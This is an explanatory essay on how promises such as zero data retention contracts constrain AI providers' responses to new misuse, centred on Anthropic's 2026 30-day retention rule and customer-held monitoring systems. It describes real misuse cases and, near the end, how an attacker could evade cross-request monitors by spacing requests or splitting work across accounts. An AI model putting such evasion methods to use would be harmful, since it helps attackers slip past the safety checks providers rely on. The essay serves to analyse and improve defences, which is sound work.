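# Precommitments that bind safety responses before new threats are known

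## What a precommitment is, and how it can block a response to a new threat

Companies that sell access to AI models often promise business customers that they will delete each prompt and the model's answer as soon as the answer has been sent. Suppose a company has made this promise, and its security staff then learn of an attack that looks harmless in any single prompt and can be detected only by examining several hundred together. To catch it, the staff would have to keep prompts for a while, which would break the company's promise.

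Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the Claude and GPT models, both ran into this problem in 2026 with an arrangement usually called zero data retention (ZDR). Under the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores no prompts or responses after returning the response to the customer's software. But Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Larger operations, such as state espionage or data extortion, may not show in any single request. Detecting misuse across many requests, known as cross-request detection, requires someone to store those requests for a time. Anthropic decided to store 30 days of traffic for its strongest models. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), previewed a system meant to find the patterns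 without showing its staff the content.

The deletion promise is a precommitment, which is a promise made now that limits what its maker may do later, in circumstances not yet known. It is difficult because of those unknown circumstances. A firm that promises to delete prompts for the next three years doesn't know what attackers will try in that time, or how much its own future models could help them.

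Credibility is the degree to which those who rely on a promise can expect its maker to keep it when keeping it is costly.

### Why a promise has to hurt sometimes

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) argues in *Institutional commitments and democracy* that committing to a plan is pointless when nobody has an incentive to depart from it. For example, a contract that requires a company to delete a customer's prompts makes no difference if the company would delete them anyway because storage costs money and nobody there wants to read them. The contract starts to matter when the company would rather keep the data.

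The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes a similar argument about trust from David Gauthier. He considers people who would all gain by cooperating, though each could gain more by cheating. They can cooperate only if they trust one another, and the only partner worth trusting is one who keeps promises even when breaking them would bring a greater benefit. A hospital that sends patient records through a model faces this problem. It has obligations to its patients, and it must hand over the records before it can see whether the provider (the company that offers the model) will keep its promises. If the provider deletes records only when deletion is convenient, the hospital would do better not to send them.

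A useful promise will therefore sometimes hurt the provider, for either of two reasons. The provider may want the data because it is valuable, which is the temptation the customer wanted to rule out. Or it may want the data because it has discovered an attack that nobody had thought of when the lawyers wrote the contract. The customer can't easily tell which reason applies, and a provider that gave in to temptation would have a strong incentive to say it needed the data for security.

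The legal scholar David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, calls the danger in the second case overcommitment, where a promise nobody can modify becomes a trap when circumstances change. He gives the example of the US Supreme Court's 1819 ruling that a state charter was a binding contract. The ruling made the states' promises believable, which helped them attract private money for roads and canals. But if those charters implied a monopoly, their holders could shut out the railways that came later or demand payment to let them through.

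The Court settled the question in 1837. The owners of a toll bridge in Boston had sued over a second bridge 260 feet away, and the Court sided with the state because the first bridge's charter did not explicitly grant a monopoly. Justice Story dissented, arguing that nobody would invest on such terms. Law thinks the majority found a decent way out, because explicit promises remained binding and careful investors learned to get the monopoly in writing. It could work only once, though, since everyone drafted later charters to prevent it.

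### The parts of a promise

Imagine a company that uses an AI model to translate documents for law firms. It promises to delete each document within an hour of sending back the translation. It may keep a document longer if a court orders it to. It may change these terms after giving 60 days' written notice and its reasons. That small promise has five elements:

1. Who it protects: the law firms, and behind them the firms' own clients, who never signed anything.
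2. What it requires: deletion within an hour.
3. What triggers it: the company sends back a translation.
4. Its escape clause, the term that says when the company may depart from the promise: a court order.
5. Its amendment procedure, the rules for changing the text, including who decides, with what notice and with what reasons: here the company decides alone, with 60 days' written notice and an explanation.

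Now suppose the company learns that one customer, posing as a law firm, has been using the service to forge court letters one paragraph at a time. No paragraph looks odd by itself, so the company wants to keep this customer's documents for a week and read them in sequence. The escape clause doesn't apply because no court has ordered this. The company could use the amendment procedure, but that would take 60 days and notify the forger along with everyone else.

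An escape clause for suspected fraud would have let the company act the same afternoon, but it would also have let the company keep anything it called suspicious. Real contracts involve the same tradeoff. Anthropic has described its ZDR agreements as making an exception for storage needed "to comply with law or combat misuse", and "combat misuse" could cover a great deal. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after telling them in writing. One variant allows this only where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk, and OpenAI may then keep flagged material and have people read it. That term is partly an escape clause and partly an amendment procedure, and a customer who read only the promise of zero data retention would miss it.

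Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes a commitment to follow a rule from a commitment not to change it. Article 79 of Germany's constitution, for example, puts certain other articles beyond amendment, but on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading a legislature could amend Article 79 itself. Likewise, a company can follow its policy fully and still do as it likes if it rewrites the policy first.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' published policies on severe risks. Of the changes that mattered, 64% did not appear clearly in the developer's own account of the revision, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are tentative. A developer may also weaken a commitment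 in good faith because the original was a poor one, but as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat when the developer gives no change log or reasons.

### Three kinds of promise, and who relies on them

Data deletion contracts are the simplest kind of precommitment. A named customer signs one and relies on it, often because that customer has made promises to other people. OpenAI says its customers handle financial records, health data and unpublished research, and that mandatory storage can conflict with those organizations' obligations to the people they serve.

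A usage policy is a provider's published rules for how customers may use its models. It binds customers, but in practice it also binds the provider, because customers spend months building products that they expect the rules to keep allowing. Governments rely on these rules too, and a government that buys access may want the permitted uses fixed in its contract so that the provider can't change them on its own.

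The third kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. It usually centers on if-then commitments, which promise that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described the 2023 original as an attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written". Under that original, the company was to bring in stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model could help someone make biological weapons. Such promises do affect what developers do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because a new model had set off an early warning, or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

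Safety frameworks are unusual promises because the public relies on them. Philosophers usually hold that a promise creates a duty only to the particular people who received it, and it is hard to say who received a safety framework. Someone worried about engineered pandemics may never have used the model, so they can't threaten to take their business elsewhere, as a hospital that uses it could.

### What a provider does about a new attack

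A provider first has to notice the attack, mostly by using classifiers, automated systems that check prompts and answers for signs of misuse. The systems OpenAI already ran under ZDR judged each interaction separately, so they could catch a blatant request but miss an attack spread over many interactions.

Next, investigators examine the flagged prompt. It might come from a criminal or from a researcher testing defences, and they can often tell which from the surrounding prompts. They also try to find out how the method works and whether other accounts are using it.

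With that knowledge, the provider can close the accounts involved and change its filters to stop the method, whoever tries it next. If nobody had thought to prohibit the use, the provider can change its rules. If filters and rules don't seem enough, it can delay a model or restrict who gets it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the company's Mythos models as open only to approved partners. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had slowed its next model over critical cyber risk, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

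The three kinds of promise get in the way at different points.

| Step | Data deletion contract | Usage policy, or contract on permitted uses | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can block cross-request detection; checks on single requests still run | Little effect | May require monitoring |
| Investigate | Can block reading past prompts, unless the customer hands them over | Little effect | Little effect |
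| Change filters | Slows the work, since staff have fewer real examples | Can block a filter that would stop a permitted use | May decide which filters come first |
| Close accounts | Leaves less evidence to act on | Can block closure if the customer kept to the agreed uses | Little effect |
| Change rules | Little effect | Can block or delay the change | Little effect |
| Withhold a model | Little effect | Can block withdrawal if the contract guarantees access | Often requires withholding; can block a release |

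A contract that requires a provider to delete data can keep it from detecting an attack, which also blocks any response that depends on detection. The contract may cover only storage and not mention account closures, but a provider that never noticed the attack won't know which account to close.

Safety frameworks are again the exception, because they mostly require responses. Anthropic says its own framework led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. But a framework can block a sensible response that its drafters did not foresee. Suppose attackers start using another company's model to find flaws in hospital software, and the quickest remedy is to give the hospitals' engineers a stronger model so they can find the flaws first. A promise to withhold the stronger model, written with attackers in mind, would also keep it from those engineers. The drafters could have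 allowed for this, but only if they had thought of it. A framework can also delay a response by keeping engineers busy on the safeguard it names when the new attack requires a different one.

### Forbidden, slow or expensive

A commitment can remove a response altogether or leave it available with a penalty, and Sánchez-Cuenca treats these as the two basic ways to commit oneself. Hernán Cortés sank his boats, so his army could not sail home. Someone on a diet might instead authorise their boss to cut their pay by 5% for every kilo gained, which would penalise overeating but leave it possible.

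Like a diet, a written promise can usually be broken. A provider that has promised to delete prompts could start storing them tomorrow, though it would face lawsuits and lose customers. Sánchez-Cuenca concludes that commitments made of rules are never fully credible, because people can always override a rule.

Deletion is partly an exception, though. Once a provider has deleted Monday's prompts, breaking the promise on Tuesday will not bring them back. The provider can still break the promise and start keeping prompts, but it loses another day of evidence for each day it spends deciding.

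Notice periods delay a response, and the delay matters more when the attack is short. A 60-day notice period is only a nuisance when the threat is a fraud that runs for a year, but it prevents any response in time to stop an attack that is over in a weekend.

A provider that doesn't want to break an existing promise can take the expensive route of making a new one with different terms. In June 2026 Anthropic applied its storage rule to a new class of "Covered Models", its term for models subject to extra rules, and left older models under their old agreements. Customers who could not accept storage kept the deletion promise but went without the newest models. Anthropic has since offered some of them a temporary exemption.

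## Zero data retention contracts and Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026

A business had to request zero data retention, and Anthropic had to approve it. Each approval covered only one organization, so a company with three separate organizations on the platform needed three approvals.

Zero data retention (ZDR) also allowed some storage. In early June 2026, Anthropic's public terms still contained the exception for storage needed "to comply with law or combat misuse". Signed contracts may differ, and Anthropic tells customers to check their own. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers for every ZDR customer. It could also keep a conversation for up to two years if it flagged the conversation as a violation of its usage policy.

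Suppose a bank employee asked Claude to explain a flaw in payment software. Anthropic would normally delete the question and answer but keep its classifier's results. If the classifier had flagged the exchange as a violation, Anthropic might keep the whole exchange until 2028.

Some features fell outside the promise because they can't work without storage. Anthropic kept batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deleted them, and it described using such features as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement". Consumer plans and most of Claude's own apps had no ZDR. A careful customer could know these limits in advance, and could count on Anthropic to delete an ordinary, unflagged prompt sent through the API, which connects a customer's software to the model.

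### The change of 9 June

Anthropic had hinted at a change in February. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, included a goal on data retention. In that goal, now archived in *Previous goals* (2026), the company wrote that offering ZDR to all customers would "greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". It promised an internal report by 1 April and, within six weeks of the report, either a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none.

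Staff sent the report to the company's leadership on 29 March. On 5 May, Anthropic decided against a new goal, according to the roadmap's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It was already working on retention for "certain future models" and didn't think a public deadline would help. Customers may have heard more in private, but publicly they had only five weeks' warning that retention would change for some models, and the 30-day period wasn't mentioned.

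The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly against cyber and biological misuse, and is open to the general public. Anthropic would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, both on its own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule would also apply to any later model that Anthropic designated a Covered Model. Older models stayed under their existing terms.

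The rule also affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic directly. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude in its Copilot coding assistant, told users that Fable 5 required data retention, unlike Copilot's other Claude models.

Anthropic would let its employees read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations using tools that blocked copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter would record each access. After 30 days Anthropic would delete the data automatically unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

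Some of this wording loosened over the following months.

| Term | June 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What lets staff read a conversation | A flag for "potential serious harm", or the customer's written request | A "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
| Reviewers' tools | Block export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond the period | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |
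| Storage period | 30 days | "At least 30 days" in the November list of Covered Models |
| Exception in ordinary ZDR agreements | "Combat misuse" | "Combat misuse or harm" |

Every edit gives Anthropic more discretion or customers less assurance, though each is small and some may only describe the same practice more accurately. Reviewers may well still use tools that block copying. The version online in October still gave 9 June as its effective date and did not indicate that the text had changed since. A customer who had agreed to the June wording would have had to compare the two versions line by line to find the changes. Zhu found the same problem with revisions of safety frameworks.

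### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The argument that the June rule departed from existing contracts starts with how Anthropic had described ZDR. It covered certain interfaces, chiefly the one through which software sends Claude a message, and was not limited to particular models. A hospital that signed up in 2025 could reasonably expect the same terms to apply to the next model offered through the same interface. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes roughly this view and says the rule forced an exception to contracts that customers already had.

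Keeping the old terms for old models also becomes less valuable each year, because providers retire old models. If Anthropic eventually put every model it still offered on the list, a ZDR contract would cover nothing, even though nobody had broken it. This seems unlikely to happen soon, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the rule took effect and it was not on the November list.

Anthropic may also have been relying on the exception in its contracts that allowed storage to combat misuse, though this seems unlikely. It says it needs the 30 days of traffic to detect misuse, and the wording of the exception barely allows that reading. But Anthropic's own explanation of the exception concerned conversations it had flagged. If the exception also let the company store everything from everyone, in case some of it turned out to matter, Anthropic would have promised the customer nothing.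 Anthropic also didn't act as if it read the exception this way, since it required ZDR customers to turn storage on when it could have started storing their prompts without asking.

That requirement is the best evidence for the third reading, that Anthropic attached new terms to a new product. A company that took no action kept its existing arrangement. Customers on Anthropic's own platform could turn on retention for one workspace, a subdivision of their account, and keep ZDR in the others. Customers of Microsoft's cloud had to create a separate subscription. Google Cloud asks for consent once per project, from someone with authority to bind the organization, and customers who want Fable 5 must also agree to share the stored data with Anthropic.

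The new-product reading fits the public terms best. A customer whose contract promised ZDR for future models might still have a good complaint, but the public can't see the wording of individual contracts. The weakness of this reading is that it makes the promise smaller than many customers had thought. The promise covers deletion only for models that Anthropic chooses not to designate, and the company makes that choice after the customer has signed.

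### Why checking one request at a time misses some misuse

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about the problem but chose a different remedy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask any of these questions, but together they begin to look like a plan to break in.

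Anthropic justified the June rule by citing campaigns it had reported in 2025. In one, a suspected state-sponsored group ran largely automated espionage attacks. Others involved data extortion, in which criminals steal files and threaten to publish them unless they are paid.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more detailed cases from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to get export-controlled goods to Russian customers through other countries. Anthropic found this case hard to detect because any purchasing department produces requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches.

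Deception can be just as hard to detect from within a single conversation. An app studio based in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and over two weeks in April these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk and believed they were talking to a real person.

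Stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to reach the model, pose the most difficult problem for a promise to delete data. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic can vet a hospital thoroughly before granting it zero data retention and still delete the evidence against someone who steals the hospital's key.

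### What ten weak signals add up to

A pattern of requests can be much stronger evidence that an account is malicious than a single request. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is three times as likely as an ordinary one to make a certain kind of request. Before any such request, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999.

One request of this kind triples the odds to 3:9,999, or a chance of about 0.03%. A provider that closed accounts on that basis would remove more than 3,000 innocent customers for each attacker. But if each further request is independent evidence, it triples the odds again, so after *n* requests the odds are 3ⁿ:9,999.

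| Suspicious requests | Odds that the account is malicious | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9,999 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 243 to 9,999 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 9,999 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 9,999 | 86% |

At 86%, about one in seven suspected accounts is still innocent. That level of certainty is ample reason for an investigator to review an account, but perhaps not to close it without a review.

Real requests are not independent, because they come in clumps. A hospital's security team testing its own servers may ask ten such questions in an afternoon, all for the same innocent reason, so an investigator learns very little from the nine that follow the first. Suppose the first request still triples the odds, but each later one multiplies them by only 1.2. After ten requests, the chance is about 0.15%, compared with 86% when the requests were treated as independent.

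The calculation also leaves out the account's other requests. Suppose this kind of suspicious request makes up one in every 1,000 requests from ordinary accounts and three in every 1,000 from attackers. An account with ten suspicious requests out of 10,000 matches the ordinary rate, since an attacker would have sent about 30. Ten out of twenty would be much stronger evidence of an attacker.

Attackers can also keep the count low by spreading their requests over many accounts. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. A provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can add up the evidence.

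This arithmetic doesn't strictly require storing prompts. A provider that already knows which kind of request to look for can keep a running count, and Anthropic was already keeping classifier results under ZDR. Stored prompts let an investigator read the context around the ten requests to tell whether they came from the hospital's security team or an intruder. They also let staff search past requests for a warning sign that nobody was counting at the time, which matters when the company learns of an attack after the evidence has arrived.

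### How much has the stored data caught?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for misuse that it caught because of the 30-day rule, even in its September threat report. Nearly all the misuse in that report took place on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover and for which approved customers can still have zero data retention. The only case on a Mythos-class model was illicit distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's answers.

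This doesn't prove that the rule is useless, because the new models were out for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and their other safeguards may have sent attackers elsewhere. In one case, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu did all the work on Claude's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones block that kind of request. But those classifiers check single requests and don't need stored data.

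In another of the biology cases, a platform gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and used a ZDR service to hide what they sent. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026 after a classifier blocked one request, for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The developers also had accounts outside the ZDR channel, which probably helped the investigators. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR. A check on a single request was enough to find the operation, and ZDR caused trouble only later, when Anthropic tried to shut the operation down.

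The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page review of the dangers of its own models. According to a security researcher's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer it belonged to, and caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. The researcher adds that this is the standard argument for keeping logs in any security program.

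The "several" attacks in the Risk Report show that looking across requests works. But the report covers February to July, and the rule began in June, so some or all of those attacks may have turned up in traffic that Anthropic was already allowed to store. How much more it finds when zero data retention customers are included is hard to measure, because before June Anthropic had deleted most of the evidence of what those customers' accounts were doing.

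### What the rule cost

On 10 June, the day after the release, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the concern that a flagged conversation could expose customer data or company secrets to a rival during an investigation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had begun offering the model to its customers on 9 June.

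The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests for AI, refused to test Fable 5. Its tests are only useful if developers haven't seen the questions, so it requires a zero data retention agreement with every provider whose model it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that the foundation offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. A rule meant to make the model safer had kept the public from getting an independent measurement of its abilities. The refusal may not have lasted, since The Decoder later ran a headline comparing Fable 5 with Opus 5 on ARC's benchmark.

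*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no number. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that although businesses generally understood the security value of retention, many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms.

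Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero* warns that some kinds of legal work will probably trigger more reviews than others. A law firm defending someone accused of hacking has to discuss hacking, and a classifier may have trouble distinguishing its prompts from a hacker's. The firm also can't tell how close its prompts are to being flagged, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its criteria for what counts as unsafe.

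Anthropic said at launch that it would delete data held under the new rule after 30 days "in almost all cases". A commenter on Hacker News took "almost" to mean that the company could keep data for as long as it liked. That reading is too harsh on the June text, which gave only two grounds for keeping data longer, but it fits the October text better, because a flag from an automated system is now enough.

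In the Risk Report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule. It also said the rule carried real risks for its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

Other companies followed Anthropic's 30-day rule only in part. OpenAI said in August that approved business customers could have zero data retention even with its most capable models. Google Cloud logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default for several families of OpenAI models and for Fable and Mythos, though customers can opt out for some models if the provider approves.

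Anthropic said it would not train models on the stored prompts or use them for anything other than safety, but nobody outside the company can easily check that. The rule upset Microsoft and many regulated businesses, who were free to leave, and a company mainly after training data would be unlikely to risk that. This makes the security explanation more believable. Judging whether the rule was worth upsetting these customers would require figures on what it caught, which are missing.

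### Temporary ZDR for some customers

In September Anthropic made a partial concession with a plan called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitored data in their own cloud storage. According to The Stack, the plan resulted from consultations with companies in regulated industries and the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of several large US financial institutions.

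Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR. Anthropic limits this to a customer's own internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may offer it to their business customers. Anthropic contacts organizations it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. The approved partners who use the Mythos models do not get this option. Real-time classifiers still run on all traffic.

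The exemption is hard to reconcile with the Risk Report, in which Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic may now think the eligible customers are unlikely to attack anyone. That is probably true of a large bank, but someone could still steal the bank's API key, and the Risk Report gives that kind of attack as a reason for looking across requests. It may also be that Anthropic was losing customers it wanted to keep, and accepted some extra risk for a few months to get them back.

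Anthropic also "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". The word "including" means that it can do so for other reasons too. A bank that builds an internal tool on Fable 5.2 under these terms has ZDR today but would be wise to plan for losing it at short notice.

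## Monitoring for misuse when the customer holds the data

A provider can look for patterns across many requests without storing them itself, if the customer stores them and lets the provider's software read them. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. EFS lets eligible customers use Anthropic's strongest models without leaving 30 days of traffic on Anthropic's servers.

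OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API documentation now lists PSP among the data settings and refers customers to a white paper and a setup guide. Anthropic's system arrived in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on the 23rd that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic calls this stage a public beta but still decides who is eligible. Customers can apply through Anthropic's form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but applying does not guarantee access.

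### One stolen key, followed through both systems

Suppose a thief has stolen an insurance company's API key. On Monday the thief asks a model to explain an error message from a hospital's appointment system, and on Thursday asks how such systems usually store passwords. The insurer's own programmers might make either request.

In the main version of OpenAI's system, ZDR with PSP, the model answers Monday's question and the older safety checks examine that exchange by itself. The question and answer stay in storage that the insurer has set up and controls. On Thursday, OpenAI's software examines the two exchanges together. If it finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI says, the insurer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, such as "cyber, high".

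OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. Meanwhile, the insurer's staff can look up the conversations, find that none of their programmers wrote them, and cancel the key. If OpenAI has already restricted the account, the insurer can appeal and choose to send OpenAI the conversations as evidence.

The second version, Private Retention with PSP, applies when OpenAI has told a customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR. OpenAI then stores content on its own servers, and no employee may read it unless required by law. In August OpenAI said the customer would control the encryption keys for content stored this way. The API documentation says that OpenAI encrypts the logs, but its description of Private Retention doesn't say who controls the keys.

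Anthropic's approach is similar until the alert. The insurer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic. Anthropic says these systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen keys. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a detection produces a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The insurer's staff can collect it from their storage or send it to their existing security alert software, and then read the conversations themselves.

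Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud get the same monitoring, but the cloud company runs it and the data stays in that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

Anthropic's announcement says flags go directly to the customer. It doesn't say whether Anthropic receives a copy, or what it would do with one. In a statement Anthropic published, one customer was pleased to control "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", which suggests Anthropic leaves the response mostly to the customer.

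| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's servers | Customer's cloud account |
| Keys | Customer controls the storage; announcement doesn't specify the keys | Customer's, according to the August preview | Customer's, as an option |
| Review by the provider's staff | None, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | None unless the law requires it, with the same exception for images | None under fully automated review |
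| Alert to the customer | Full alert | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Alert to the provider | Category and severity | Category and severity | Announcement doesn't say |
| Enforcement | OpenAI decides; customer can appeal | OpenAI decides; customer can appeal | Customer investigates; announcement gives no role for Anthropic |
| Cost | Customer provides storage; announcement gives no price | Announcement gives no price | Free from Anthropic; customer pays its cloud provider |

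The main difference is in enforcement. OpenAI can act without waiting for the customer, but it knows almost nothing about what happened. It can't tell from a category and a severity whether the insurer's own security team was testing a server. Anthropic's customers have the conversations and can find out, but they may not want to act.

Anthropic's September plan also made customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review three separate options. A company that took only the first would store its own logs, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them. A bank that says only that it "has EFS" therefore hasn't told its clients whether such review is possible.

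### Custody and access

Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said of Anthropic's arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Custody here means holding the data and controlling how long it exists. Wells Fargo has custody of its logs, but Anthropic's software needs access to them, meaning the ability to read them, to detect anything.

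*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". Even when a company's staff cannot see the data, software that scans a conversation for signs of an attack has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored.

Customer-controlled keys change this less than the phrase suggests, because a provider's software can still use a key that the customer controls. OpenAI already sells a general encryption product, Enterprise Key Management, that works this way, though PSP may use a different method. The customer creates a master key with a cloud company such as Amazon, and according to OpenAI that key always stays outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI generates separate keys for the data and locks each of them with the master key. The customer gives OpenAI's software permission to encrypt and decrypt,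 so when the software needs to read a file, it asks the cloud company to unlock the data key.

So OpenAI can truthfully say that it never sees the master key, even though its software can read everything the key protects. The customer can withdraw permission to use the key, which makes the stored files unreadable to OpenAI, and most cloud companies can give the customer a log of each time the key was used. But the log won't show what the software did with the text after unlocking it.

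Even under ordinary ZDR, the provider's software can read a prompt, since the model has to read it to answer, but that access ends shortly after the answer. Under the new systems, the software can read the prompt again days later, so a customer that worries about what software might do with its secrets has reason to care about the change.

### What an independent check would have to verify

When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared in early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He says the hard part is verifying such a system.

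An auditor would first have to inspect the program that reads the conversations and confirm that the provider runs that same version. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running there. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement or API documentation whether PSP uses these methods.

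Attestation can prove that a particular program is running, but somebody still has to read the program and decide whether it is safe, and do so again after every update. Without updates, a monitoring system would soon be useless against new attacks. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. During an incident, engineers are under pressure to look at real data to find out what went wrong, so an auditor should check whether they have emergency access to it.

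The auditor would also have to examine what leaves the system. If an alert consists of one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it has only 64 possible values, or six bits of information. That is less than a computer normally uses to store a single letter, so one alert could not carry the text of a customer's merger plan. A free-text field for "additional details" would remove that protection.

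The categories need checking too, because whoever writes the detection rules can use them to learn about the customer's data, even if each rule returns only a yes or no. If the provider could add categories without telling anyone, it could create one for conversations about mergers, and a single alert would reveal that a bank was discussing a merger it wanted to keep secret.

Finally, the auditor would have to confirm that temporary copies are deleted. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the content has reached the customer's storage, which implies that they hold it briefly before then. A fault in the transfer could leave copies behind.

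OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. If they examine PSP, customers would have an outside assessment, which is better than a white paper in which a company describes its own design.

### A threat that neither company foresaw

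Both systems address threats the companies already knew about. Suppose a provider's investigators later learn of a new attack method in which every step looks like routine maintenance. They want to find out who has been using it and stop them.

They would first want to search past traffic, as Anthropic can when it stores the prompts itself. EFS could probably allow this, because the conversations still exist and the monitoring software can read them. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether a new detection rule would apply to past traffic or only to later traffic.

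Sources also disagree about how much old traffic customers would keep. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says customers must still keep 30 days of data. The Stack says they can store the data under their own retention policies, which could mean a shorter period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is, and that an attacker could hide by spacing out requests.

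Spacing out requests can help an attacker substantially even if the window is 30 days. Someone who makes ten suspicious requests, one every four days, will never have more than eight in the same window. In the earlier calculation with independent requests, the chance that an account was malicious was 86% after ten requests but only 40% after eight. A seven-day window would never contain more than two. A running score for each account could outlast the window, but nobody would have been scoring the new method before March.

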